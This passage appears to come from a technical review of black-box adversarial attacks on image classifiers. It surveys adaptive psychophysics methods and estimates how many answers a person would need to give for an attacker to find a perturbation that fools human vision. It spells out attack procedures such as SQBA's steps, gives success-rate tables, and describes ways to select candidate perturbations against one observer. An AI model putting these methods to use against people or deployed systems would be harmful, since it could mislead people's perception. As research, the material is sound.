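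Letham and colleagues collected their human data from one of the paper's authors, who looked at moving striped patterns and reported which half of each was scrambled. The experiment varied eight properties over 1,000 trials, all from a fixed list. They fitted a six-dimensional model to the answers and tested the adaptive rules on simulated answers from that model. The global rules again performed best, but the simulation doesn't show how accurately 1,000 adaptive trials would measure a real person's thresholds.

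*NEST* (Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun, 2024) uses a small neural network instead of a Gaussian process, partly so that the experimenter does not have to specify how similar neighbouring thresholds should be. The computer retrains the network after every trial and gives priority to stimuli where the predicted probability changes steeply, the prediction is uncertain, few earlier trials lie nearby and an answer would change many other predictions. The experiment ends when new answers hardly change the network.

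In simulations with four stimulus properties, NEST had less than half the average error of QUEST+. With one or two properties and a known type of psychometric function, QUEST+ was better. NEST's extra flexibility therefore seems useful mainly when there are several properties or the experimenter doesn't know the shape of the function.

Bruin and colleagues then tested six people, including one author, on striped patterns that varied in contrast, fineness and distance from the centre of gaze. Each person needed 354 trials on average, which took 20 to 35 minutes. The estimated thresholds generally agreed with a standard model of contrast sensitivity. This suggests that the method found the right overall pattern, but the agreement is little guide to how large each person's error was. The method also reproduced the main trends of a published five-dimensional experiment on moving patterns.

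### A four-dimensional map of colour discrimination

The most thorough test of this approach on people measured how well they tell similar colours apart. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, kept luminance constant and varied colour within a plane. The reference and comparison colours each need two coordinates, so the possible pairs form a four-dimensional space. They aimed to predict how often a person would tell any such pair apart.

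On each trial, the observer saw three rounded objects for one second. Two had the reference colour and one the comparison colour, and the observer picked the odd one out. Guessing is right a third of the time, and the threshold was 66.7% correct. Eight people aged 22 to 30 took part, two of them experimenters. Most completed 12 sessions of about an hour and a half.

Each person gave at least 12,000 answers, about half to build the map and half to check it. In the mapping half, the first 900 trials used a fixed, evenly spread list of colour pairs. AEPsych selected the other 5,100 with EAVC, updating its Gaussian process every 20 trials. When the computer was not ready in time, the experiment inserted a trial prepared in advance, adding as many as 466 trials per person.

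Hong and colleagues based their final map on a model of how the observer chooses, rather than on AEPsych's Gaussian process. In this model, each colour produces a slightly different internal impression every time, and the observer picks the object whose impression is farthest from the other two. An ellipse describes the typical spread of impressions for each colour. Its size and orientation can change across the plane, but the model penalises abrupt changes. Neighbouring colours therefore tend to have similar ellipses, so an answer about one blue also provides information about other blues.

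The model builds all the ellipses from 25 smooth patterns with 150 adjustable weights, which are fitted to about 6,000 answers, or roughly 40 per weight. Without the smoothness assumption, the experiment would have needed a separate set of trials for every colour and direction.

To check the map, each person completed 6,000 trials mixed in with the mapping trials. These covered 25 reference colours, each with one direction of colour change and 12 sizes of difference, and each combination appeared 20 times. This gave 25 conventional psychometric functions of 240 trials each. Correlations between the map's thresholds and the conventional ones averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 across the eight people. For every person, the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlapped in at least 22 of the 25 comparisons.

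The thresholds from the map were about 4% higher on average, and they tended to be slightly too high where thresholds were low and slightly too low where they were high. Hong and colleagues also tested the method on simulated answers, where the true thresholds were known. The correlation with thresholds from simulated check trials was similar, at 0.86, so much of the remaining disagreement in people may come from noise in both estimates.

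The check was not completely independent. The model did not use the check trials to fit the ellipses, but Hong and colleagues chose the strength of the smoothness assumption after collecting the data, partly by examining agreement with those trials. The reported agreement may therefore be slightly too high. Even so, 6,000 trials produced a usable map of the whole field, while the same number of conventional trials produced thresholds along only 25 lines.

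| Experiment | Dimensions | People | Trials per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns, Letham and colleagues | 8 varied, 6 in the model | 1 | 1,000, none adaptive | Adaptive rules tested only on simulated answers |
| Striped patterns, Bruin and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 354 on average | General agreement with a standard model |
| Colour pairs, Hong and colleagues | 4 | 8 | About 6,000, plus 6,000 for checking | Average correlation of 0.84 with separate measurements |

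This success doesn't carry over easily to hundreds of dimensions. Suppose each answer is informative about stimuli within a quarter of the range in each dimension. A four-dimensional field then has 4⁴, or 256, separate neighbourhoods, and 6,000 trials provide about 23 trials for each. An eight-dimensional field has 65,536 neighbourhoods, more than 10 for every trial. However, an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, not a complete map. Several experiments have similarly used people's choices to search for a single best picture.

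### Searches steered by people's choices

Mahmoud Salamati, Sadegh Soudjani and Rupak Majumdar used people's judgments to attack neural networks in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019). Their attack used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a group of candidate pictures from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best ones, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards them. The labels came from the network, and people picked the candidates that looked most like the original. With small groups of candidates and few rounds, the attack found perturbations that fooled networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

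An attack on a person could reverse these roles. The person would pick the pictures that look most like a cat, while the computer kept every candidate within the permitted perturbation size. There are 120 ways to pick the best three of ten pictures, so each choice could provide up to 6.9 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a yes/no answer. The choice would provide far less if all ten pictures looked like the same dog.

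People have guided similar searches through spaces of faces. In *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition*, Binetti and colleagues (2022) had 336 people create facial expressions of happiness, fear, sadness and anger on realistic three-dimensional heads. Each person selected the faces that best showed an emotion, and a genetic algorithm combined and randomly altered them to make the next set. People arrived at quite different expressions for the same emotion, and how they classified a new face depended on how closely it matched the expressions they had created. The search therefore found something specific to each person, as an attack on a single observer would have to.

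In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison et al., 2020), a participant uses a slider to adjust one property of a stimulus until it best fits a description, such as a pleasant chord or a serious face. The method then fixes that property and moves on to the next. A slider with 16 distinguishable positions can provide up to 4 bits per answer, and the sliders clearly outperformed an earlier method in which people chose between two stimuli. In the paper's last experiments, the sliders controlled coordinates of StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces.

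These searches work well because every point in the space is a recognisable face, and moving along one coordinate visibly changes it. The results are not adversarial perturbations, though, because a face steered towards fear does look afraid, and a person who labels it that way is correct. A generator can also move the outline of a face or an animal by several pixels, which quickly uses up an ℓ2 limit of 30. An attacker could restrict the generator to small changes, but the candidates would then be harder to tell apart.

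### How many dimensions a person could search

The cosine formula for random yes/no probes shows roughly how much a smaller space would help. If the best direction lies entirely within the family the attacker searches, 1,000 correct answers give a cosine between the estimated and best directions of 0.99 for 12 dimensions and 0.63 for 972, compared with 0.065 for the full picture. The perturbation found in 972 dimensions would be only about 1.6 times longer than necessary.

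Searching a smaller space helps people even more than it helps networks, because it also makes people's answers more reliable. A random probe of ℓ2 size 30 moves 0.08 units across the boundary in the full picture, about 1 unit in 972 dimensions, and almost 9 units in 12. The table extends the earlier unpublished calculation to these cases, with the same flat boundary and observer.

| Dimensions searched | Correct answers | Trials worth one noise-free probe | Cosine after 1,000 trials | Cosine after 10,000 trials |
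|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 50.2% | 35,000 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 972 | 52.6% | 230 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 72% | 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Reducing the dimensions by a factor of 155 reduces the number of queries to a network by the same factor, but it reduces the number of trials with this observer by a factor of about 24,000, or 155 squared. Even so, 972 dimensions are too many, because after 10,000 trials the perturbation would be six times longer than necessary.

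If a perturbation twice the minimum length is acceptable, this observer could search about 90 dimensions with 1,000 trials and 280 with 10,000. These numbers depend strongly on the observer. Someone ten times as sensitive would need three or four trials to match one noise-free probe in 972 dimensions, and 1,000 trials would give a cosine of 0.4.

The calculation so far assumes that the best direction lies within the family. A randomly chosen family of 972 dimensions would contain, on average, only 0.65% of the squared length of that direction. With 1,000 noise-free answers, searching it would give a perturbation about 20 times longer than necessary, compared with 15 times for a search of the full picture. The family must contain at least 1.1% of the squared length to do better than the full search.

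A person would need a much better family. If it contained a tenth of the squared length, each probe would move the picture a shorter distance across the boundary, so the observer would need about ten times as many trials per noise-free probe. The best perturbation within the family would also be 3.2 times longer than the best one overall. If a person's nearest boundary were 10 units away, even an exhaustive search of this family would find nothing shorter than about 32 units, just over the limit of 30.

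There is no good evidence that the families of perturbations used against networks contain this much of a human-fooling perturbation. Shukla and colleagues adjusted the size of their low-frequency family by attacking networks on a small set of pictures, and Liu and colleagues checked their frequency patterns against networks' sensitivity. Low-frequency perturbations may be a poor choice for fooling people, because many resemble shadows or coloured light. A soft blue tint across half a picture of a dog may change a network's label, but people are used to recognising dogs in all kinds of light.

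Measurements of human contrast sensitivity could show which frequencies people see most easily, but a visible change doesn't necessarily alter the category people perceive. Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in part of another photograph did not work, although the direction from one photograph towards another seems a more natural guess. The perturbations they made using surrogate models did work, so small perturbations can fool people.

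An experimenter can also use those perturbations to test a family quickly before running an attack. The first step is to calculate how much of their squared length lies within the family, which requires no human trials. If the share is large, the experimenter can show people only the part inside the family and see whether they still change their answers. A family that fails this test could still contain other perturbations that fool humans, but the experimenter would have little reason to run thousands of trials looking for them.

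## Starting from a perturbation computed on a model

An attacker can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and so get a direction without querying the target. The attacker then queries the target only to choose between candidate perturbations, adjust their size or correct their direction. This works because a perturbation that causes one network to misclassify an input often has the same effect on other networks, which computer scientists call transfer.

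### Attacks with one query or a few hundred

The version that needs the fewest queries submits the perturbed picture once. Elsayed and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on ten networks together and tried them on two others, one adversarially trained. With changes of 32 or 40 steps out of 255, the attacks succeeded on 57% to 89% of pictures, depending on category and condition. Turning the perturbations upside down reduced this to under 1.5%, so their effect came from their pattern and not just their size.

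A second query can test a candidate from a different surrogate. If two candidates each had a 57% chance of working and failed independently, at least one would work on 82% of pictures. The real gain is probably smaller, because perturbations from different surrogates are likely to fail on the same pictures.

SQBA (Small-Query Black-Box Attack), which Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) introduced in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, uses further queries to shrink the perturbation:

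1. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient for the original picture and keeps only the sign of each number. This is the starting direction.
2. The attacker bisects between the perturbed picture and the original to find the target's decision boundary.
3. The attacker computes more surrogate gradients at several points between the two pictures and tries a short step along each. The best one brings the picture closest to the original while the target still gives a wrong label.
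4. The attacker moves the picture along that gradient and bisects towards the original again.
5. When these moves become very short, the attacker switches to random probes like HopSkipJump's, but uses about a tenth as many per round.

The gradients in step 3 come from points at least a fifth of the way from the original picture to the perturbed one, because gradients closer to the original point almost the same way as the existing perturbation. Farther out, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to it, which gives the attacker a new direction to try.

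Park and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was at most a tenth of the picture's. For a 224 by 224 picture with intensities around 0.5, that limit is about 19. The table gives ranges because they attacked each network with two surrogates.

| Target network | Picture size | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32 × 32 | 28–38% | 40–52% | 79–82% |
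| MobileNet-V2 | 32 × 32 | 72% | 80–84% | 96–98% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | 224 × 224 | 30–34% | 37–38% | 53–55% |
| VGG-16 | 224 × 224 | 58–66% | 63–69% | 76–81% |

On the larger pictures, most of the successes came within the first 100 queries. Against VGG-16, SQBA with the better surrogate had a success rate of 65.5% after 100 queries, and another 900 queries raised that by only 15 percentage points. The best attack without a surrogate reached 11.4% after 100 queries. The Biased Boundary Attack also uses a surrogate's gradients, but Park and colleagues started it from random noise, and it reached 6.3%. Much of SQBA's advantage therefore seems to come from its starting direction.

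That advantage almost disappeared against adversarially trained networks. With 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded against two such networks on 22.5% and 31.9% of small pictures, compared with 22.1% and 27.6% for HopSkipJump, which uses no surrogate. The surrogates were conventionally trained, so their gradients were probably a poor guide to the targets' weaknesses.

### Surrogate directions in a ray search

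The obvious way to add a surrogate to Sign-OPT is to test the surrogate's gradient along with the random probes. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this Prior-Sign-OPT. Its weakness is that a good surrogate gets no more weight than a random probe. With 200 probes, even a perfect surrogate direction is only one of 200 equally weighted directions, and the combined direction has a cosine of 0.07 with the correct direction.

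Their other attack, Prior-OPT, measures how useful each surrogate is. The attacker first combines the random probes into one direction, using one query per probe. The attacker then tilts the current direction slightly towards each surrogate's gradient and the combined random direction in turn, and bisects to see how much each tilt changes the distance to the boundary. The attacker gives more weight to directions that change the distance more. Bisection takes several queries per direction, but only a few directions need it.

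Ma and colleagues tested Prior-OPT with up to five surrogates. The table gives the average untargeted ℓ2 perturbation after 1,000 queries.

| Target network | No surrogate (Sign-OPT) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 86.4 | 69.4 | 41.2 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| GC ViT | 57.9 | 50.5 | 36.1 | 33.2 | 33.4 |

The single surrogate was ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101. It halved the perturbation for ResNet-101 but helped much less against the two vision transformers. Adding ConViT, another vision transformer, helped a lot against both. So a surrogate's similarity to the target appears to matter more than the number of surrogates, at least at this budget.

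The starting direction also matters at small budgets. In a comparison on the network ViT, Prior-OPT started from the best of 100 random directions, and SQBA started from a perturbation computed on a surrogate model. After 1,000 queries, the average perturbation size was 26.5 for Prior-OPT, which used two surrogates, and 12.9 for SQBA, which used one. By 5,000 queries, Prior-OPT's perturbations were smaller, averaging 4.9 compared with 6.2.

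Xu and colleagues added surrogates to their momentum-based attack to create PARS-OPT. On CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, its untargeted success rate with two surrogates was 48.7% after 2,000 queries and 78.8% after 10,000, compared with 16.2% and 30.7% without surrogates. Targeted attacks gained less. On the Swin Transformer, two surrogates reduced the average targeted perturbation after 2,000 queries only from 38.9 to 36.5. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with two surrogates produced a larger perturbation after 20,000 queries than Sign-OPT with none, 18.0 compared with 16.3. One difficulty with targeted attacks, according to Ma and colleagues, is that a direction that leads to the chosen category in the target network may lead to a different category in the surrogate, so the attacker has to compute the surrogate's gradient for some other category.

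### How close the surrogate has to be

Ma and colleagues also worked out how much a surrogate improves the estimated direction. Let α be the cosine between a surrogate's direction and the target's true one, and let A be the sum of α² over s surrogates whose directions are mutually perpendicular. With n random probes, Prior-OPT's average squared cosine is

A + (1 − A)·(2(n − 1)/π + 1)/(d − s).

Suppose a surrogate's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the shortest path to the target's decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, following the surrogate's direction gives a perturbation 10 times longer than the shortest one. Adding 1,000 correct answers to random probes in the full 150,528 dimensions reduces this ratio to 8.4. The same probes without the surrogate give a ratio of 15.4.

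By the same formula, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 replaces about 2,400 probes, and one with a cosine of 0.3 replaces about 21,000. The observer in the earlier examples needs 35,000 trials to match one noise-free probe, so even the weaker surrogate would replace more than 80 million trials. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.01 would replace only 24 probes, and its perturbation would be 100 times too long. The number of trials saved therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the surrogate's sensitive directions match the observer's.

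Nobody can calculate this cosine for a person, but an experimenter can compare its size across surrogates. When the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a surrogate's direction is inversely proportional to the cosine. If an observer's threshold is 18 along one surrogate's direction and 24 along another's, the first cosine is a third larger than the second.

### What these perturbations do to people

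Three groups have tested surrogate-made perturbations on people, with very different results.

| Study | Pictures and viewing time | Limit | Observers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 256 × 256 pixels, 63 or 71 ms, then masked | ℓ∞ of 32 or 40 | 38, with 140 to 950 trials each | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Two 256 × 256 versions side by side, no time limit | ℓ∞ of 2 to 16 | 389 to 396 per experiment, with 104 trials each | Choices shifted by 3 to 7 percentage points |
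| Gaziv and colleagues | 224 × 224 pixels, 200 ms, no mask | ℓ2 up to 30 | Online workers | About 90% of reports left the original category and 60% named the target |

**Brief viewing.** The error estimate for Elsayed and colleagues' experiment comes from a later reanalysis by Veerabadran and colleagues. Most people did one or more of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. In 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task, the person was less accurate with the perturbation than with the same pattern upside down. The other 30 showed no such drop, so the effect was far from reliable for individuals.

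More errors could mean that the perturbation hid part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in the cat-and-dog task. People chose the category the perturbation aimed for significantly more often than chance in all three tasks. This is good evidence that the perturbations made people choose a particular category more often. A few pictures had a stronger effect, including a spider that people often reported as a snake, but typical pictures did not fool anyone who had time to look.

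In one of Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, people had unlimited time to view two perturbed versions of a picture, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Their choices depended on whether they were asked which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. Always picking the more distorted version would not produce this difference. But people made few errors when categorising single pictures, even with changes of 16 steps, so this too was a shift in preference rather than a change of category.

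With changes of 2 steps, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, and a network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. An experimenter would need about 2,400 trials with one observer and one pair of pictures for the 95% confidence interval around 52% to exclude 50%. Twenty pairs would take 48,000 trials, well beyond the human-scale budget.

When people compared perturbations computed on transformer surrogates with those computed on convolutional ones, they judged the transformers' versions more like the target category 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that it was important to blur pictures as the eye does before passing them to the networks, but Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong benefit.

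Of the three studies, only Gaziv and colleagues' shows widespread changes in the category people reported. Perturbations from conventionally trained networks hardly affected people's reports, even at an ℓ2 size of 30. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks disrupted them more, with the strongest effect from networks trained against perturbations of size 3 and weaker effects from those trained against size 1 or size 10. Disrupting people's reports still took perturbations about twice as large as those that disrupted a similar adversarially trained network to the same degree.

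Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, whereas the time limit mattered in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. The attack also worked on unfamiliar kinds of picture. People named the target category on 55% of trials when the starting pictures came from the internet and social media, and on 70% when they were random noise.

These percentages are averages over people and pictures, but they still limit how many combinations of person and picture could have resisted the attack. If 90% of all reports named a category other than the original, at most a fifth of the combinations can have had a 50% or lower chance of producing such a report. At least four fifths would therefore meet the more-than-half criterion for an untargeted attack. For targeted attacks, where the average was 60%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only a fifth. Both minimums are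 approximate, partly because Gaziv and colleagues corrected their averages for lapses.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly finds that small perturbed photographs that fool the best-defended networks often fool people too. But people who change their answer are not necessarily wrong. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that hard or ambiguous pictures and visual illusions should not count as adversarial examples. Some of Gaziv and colleagues' perturbed pictures may be ambiguous, because they contain recognisable features of both animals.

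The list of answers people choose from can also make them seem easier to fool. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict a network's label for pictures designed to fool it, including ones that looked like television static. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that much of this agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. An experimenter attacking a person should therefore offer several plausible wrong categories in addition to the correct one and the target.

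### What a person's answers could add

Gaziv and colleagues used no human answers to make their perturbations, so an experimenter could use the whole human-scale budget to improve them. The simplest way is to make several candidates and keep the one that works best. Showing k candidates r times each takes k·r trials.

Suppose an experimenter has 20 perturbed versions of one dog picture, all aimed at "cat" and within the ℓ2 limit of 30. Showing each version 50 times takes 1,000 trials, or 80 minutes at 750 an hour. If the best version gets 30 "cat" answers out of 50, its estimated success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 72%, so the experimenter can't yet be confident that it fools the observer more than half the time.

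That interval is also too optimistic, because picking the highest score favours candidates that scored well by chance. If the observer's true rate of answering "cat" were 50% for all 20 candidates, the highest score would average about 63%. The experimenter should therefore show the winner again, say 200 times, for a total of 1,200 trials, and use only the new answers, not the earlier ones. If 120 of the new answers are "cat", the interval runs from 53% to 67%, and the perturbation meets the criterion.

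The selection may still have missed the best candidate. If one of the 20 candidates has a true success rate of 60% and the other 19 have 50%, showing each 50 times ranks the best one first only about a third of the time. If the best one's true rate is 90%, showing each 20 times identifies it about 96% of the time. Selection therefore takes few trials when the candidates differ a lot, and makes little difference to the result when they don't.

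An adaptive method can use the trials better. The experimenter could show 20 candidates 10 times each, then the best 10 another 20 times each, the best 5 another 40 times each, and the best 2 another 100 times each. This takes 800 trials and gives each finalist 170, whereas an even split would give every candidate 40. However, a good candidate may be dropped if its results in the first 10 trials are poor by chance.

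If several candidates fool the observer almost every time at full size, an experimenter can use a staircase to find which one works at the smallest size, though 64 trials per candidate would be too few to detect small differences between them.

Human answers could also help to combine candidates. Suppose 12 surrogates give mutually perpendicular directions, of which three have a cosine of 0.2 with the observer's best direction and the other nine have a cosine of zero. An experimenter who doesn't know which three are useful might add all 12 equally, which gives a perturbation 5.8 times as long as the shortest one. The best combination would be 2.9 times as long as the shortest one.

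With the same flat boundary and observer as before, 1,000 random probes within these 12 dimensions would reduce the factor to about 3.4. If the nearest boundary were 8 units away, the perturbation would shrink from 46 units to 27, within the limit of 30. This calculation is also unpublished, and real surrogates' directions overlap, so 12 networks would usually give fewer than 12 useful dimensions. But it suggests that a few hours of an observer's answers could noticeably improve a perturbation if some combination of the surrogates' directions already gives a good one.

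None of the three groups used people's answers to adjust the perturbations, although Zhou and Firestone suggested that people could help refine such attacks. Related work has changed the surrogate model instead. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020) trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. The changes had the predicted effect on both monkeys and people but were not subtle.

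In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), Chen Wei and colleagues generated handwritten digits close to networks' decision boundaries and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, an average of about 470 each. They used the answers to adjust networks to match individual people, then used those networks to generate digits that pairs of people would read differently. This suggests that a few hundred answers can make a surrogate more like one particular observer. But the digits were new pictures rather than small changes to an existing one, so the experiment doesn't show how much smaller a perturbation would be if it were computed on such a surrogate.

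## Attack success at 100 to 10,000 answers

Attacks that see only labels and use no surrogate model now usually succeed against ordinary networks within 1,000 queries if the permitted perturbation is fairly large. They do much worse when the limit is small, when the attacker wants the network to choose a particular category, or when the network is adversarially trained. Most of the difference comes from how far the permitted size exceeds the smallest perturbation that works, and nobody has measured that margin for a person.

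### Ordinary networks with a generous limit

Shukla and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random, leaving out any that the network already misclassified, and allowed 1,000 queries per photograph. The table gives the success rates of three untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at three ℓ2 limits.

| Attack | ℓ2 up to 5 | ℓ2 up to 10 | ℓ2 up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 7% | 15% | 28% |
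| Sign-OPT | 14% | 25% | 44% |
| Bayes attack | 20% | 37% | 67% |

At the limit of 20, the Bayes attack succeeded on 40% of pictures against the network Inception-v3 and on 72% against VGG-16. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the Bayes attack had a success rate of 90% with 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Neither Sign-OPT nor the OPT attack matched that rate, even with 50,000 queries.

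Liu and colleagues report higher rates for attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, which lets each intensity change by about 13 steps out of 255. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the ℓ2 size can be up to 19.4. Each rate in the next table comes from 200 ImageNet photographs. ADBA is Wang and colleagues' attack, which compares two directions at a single strength. The DPAttack column shows results for the version that chooses a block size for each picture.

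| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is 59% to 72% for the 66% rate and 94% to 99% for the 97.5% rate. DPAttack's lead over ADBA is therefore clear at 100 queries but small at 1,000.

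Many of DPAttack's successes come almost immediately. A version with a fixed block size fooled ResNet-50 on 37% of pictures within 10 queries, so its starting pattern must already have come close to fooling the classifier on those pictures. Liu and colleagues picked that block size because it gave the best results, so this rate is probably slightly too high. Among the pictures on which DPAttack succeeded within 1,000 queries, half took 36 or fewer.

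Attacks on other networks needed more queries. With the same limit and number of pictures, DPAttack's success rate on ViT-B-32 was 48% at 100 queries, 92.5% at 1,000 and 100% at 10,000. On six further networks, it ranged from 62% to 91% at 500 queries. Liu and colleagues also tested a large CLIP network with photographs from the ObjectNet collection. The success rate there was 50% at 100 queries, 78.5% at 1,000 and 92.5% at 6,000, even though the larger pictures, 336 pixels on each side, allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 29.

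These results contradict the general claim that black-box attacks need thousands to millions of queries. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, a human-scale query budget is enough to fool most undefended networks on most pictures. RayS had already reached 89.5% success on ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries in 2020.

The low success rates for HopSkipJump deserve less trust because they conflict with its inventors' tests on ResNet-50. In those tests, the median perturbation after 1,000 queries had an ℓ2 size of 9.75, so the attack would have succeeded on at least half of the pictures at a limit of 10. Shukla and colleagues found a success rate of 15% at that limit. After 5,000 queries the inventors' median was 2.30, but Liu and colleagues report a success rate of only 10% at an ℓ2 limit of 5. Different pictures, settings or versions of ResNet-50 could explain these differences.

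Liu and colleagues changed one setting, the number of probes per step, because the usual 100 would have prevented any success within 100 queries. In their tests with the ℓ∞ limit, HopSkipJump hardly improved between 500 and 5,000 queries, which is odd for an attack that keeps shrinking its perturbation. The groups that ran these comparisons were all introducing their own attacks, and they had more reason to tune those than the older ones. Poor tuning of the older attacks could have inflated DPAttack's advantage over them, but not its own high success rates.

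### Smaller limits and chosen categories

A smaller limit makes a large difference to attack success. Liu and colleagues also ran DPAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 5, about a quarter of the size that the ℓ∞ limit allows, again using 200 photographs per network.

| Queries allowed | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.0% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| 500 | 32.0% | 32.5% | 30.5% |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 44.0% | 38.5% |
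| 5,000 | 63.5% | 66.5% | 62.0% |

On ResNet-50, using five times as many queries raised the success rate from 44.5% to 63.5%, while using the larger ℓ∞ limit raised it to 97.5% with no additional queries. DPAttack's lead shrank as the query budget grew. The Tangent Attack, designed for ℓ2 limits, succeeded on 25% of pictures at 1,000 queries and on 61.5% at 5,000.

Xu and colleagues limited the ℓ2 size of the perturbation to √(0.001·d), where d is the number of values in the image, which is about 12 for 224 by 224 pixels. They attacked a CLIP network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs without a surrogate. Sign-OPT's success rate rose only from 15% at 2,000 queries to 19% at 10,000, and ARS-OPT reached 31%. Liu and colleagues' rate of 78.5% at 1,000 queries is compatible with these results because it was for a different CLIP network and a looser limit. A statement such as "CLIP can be fooled in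 1,000 queries" therefore means little without the permitted perturbation size.

Targeted attacks take several times as many queries. The next table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that Xu and colleagues found for 1,000 photographs per network. They used a version of ARS-OPT that draws its probes from a coarser grid of 56 by 56 pixels (9,408 dimensions).

| Queries | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin Transformer, untargeted | Swin Transformer, targeted |
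|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25.0 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 34.8 |
| 4,000 | 10.4 | 37.5 | 10.6 | 20.9 |
| 6,000 | 6.5 | 26.4 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Gaziv and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit of 30 for people. The average targeted perturbation falls below that limit between 4,000 and 6,000 queries on Inception-v4 and between 2,000 and 4,000 on the Swin Transformer. The pictures for Inception-v4 were larger, 299 pixels on each side, so a change of 30 is slightly weaker per pixel. The average also doesn't give the success rate, because a few very large perturbations can raise the average a lot. Still, these results suggest that 10,000 noise-free answers would be enough for targeted attacks on many pictures at a limit of 30.

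Shukla and colleagues tested targeted attacks with 1,000 queries on simpler pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, the Bayes attack made the classifier assign a randomly chosen category to 49% of the photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3, it succeeded 26% of the time. Sign-OPT succeeded on 3.5% of the photographs and 2.4% of the digits, and the OPT attack never succeeded. The untargeted Bayes attack succeeded on 70% of the CIFAR-10 photographs with half the perturbation.

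A guess is also much more likely to produce a given category when there are ten than when there are a thousand, as in ImageNet, so the Bayes attack's success rates on these small networks are probably higher than they would be on ImageNet.

### Adversarially trained networks

Liu and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-50 trained on images with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 (0.031). The success rates with 1,000 queries and 200 ImageNet photographs were as follows.

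| ℓ∞ limit | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 86.5% |

The fixed block size raised DPAttack's success rate at a limit of 0.05 to 50.5%, the highest of any attack Liu and colleagues tried. HopSkipJump reached 10.5%. On an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, the highest rate was only 22.5%. The limit was probably also 0.05, which they used in their other CIFAR-10 tests.

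In a separate comparison, raising the budget from 500 to 1,000 queries left ADBA's success rate against the defended WideResNet-50 at 45% of pictures. On ResNet-50, the same increase raised the rate from 87.5% to 93.5%. Doubling the permitted perturbation from 0.05 to 0.10 raised the rate on WideResNet-50 to 85.5%. The perturbation limit, rather than the query budget, seems to have stopped the attack on the pictures that survived at 0.05.

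### Permitted size and smallest working size

A single ratio accounts for much of this pattern. Let ε be the permitted size of the perturbation, D the size of the smallest one that fools the target, and

r = ε/D.

In the earlier flat-boundary calculation, n correct answers to random probes give a perturbation √(1 + πd/(2n)) times longer than necessary. The attack succeeds once this factor is no larger than r, so the number of answers it needs is

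n = πd / (2(r² − 1)).

When the ratio r is large, doubling the permitted size cuts the number of queries to about a quarter. As r approaches 1, the number of queries grows without limit, because only the best direction works.

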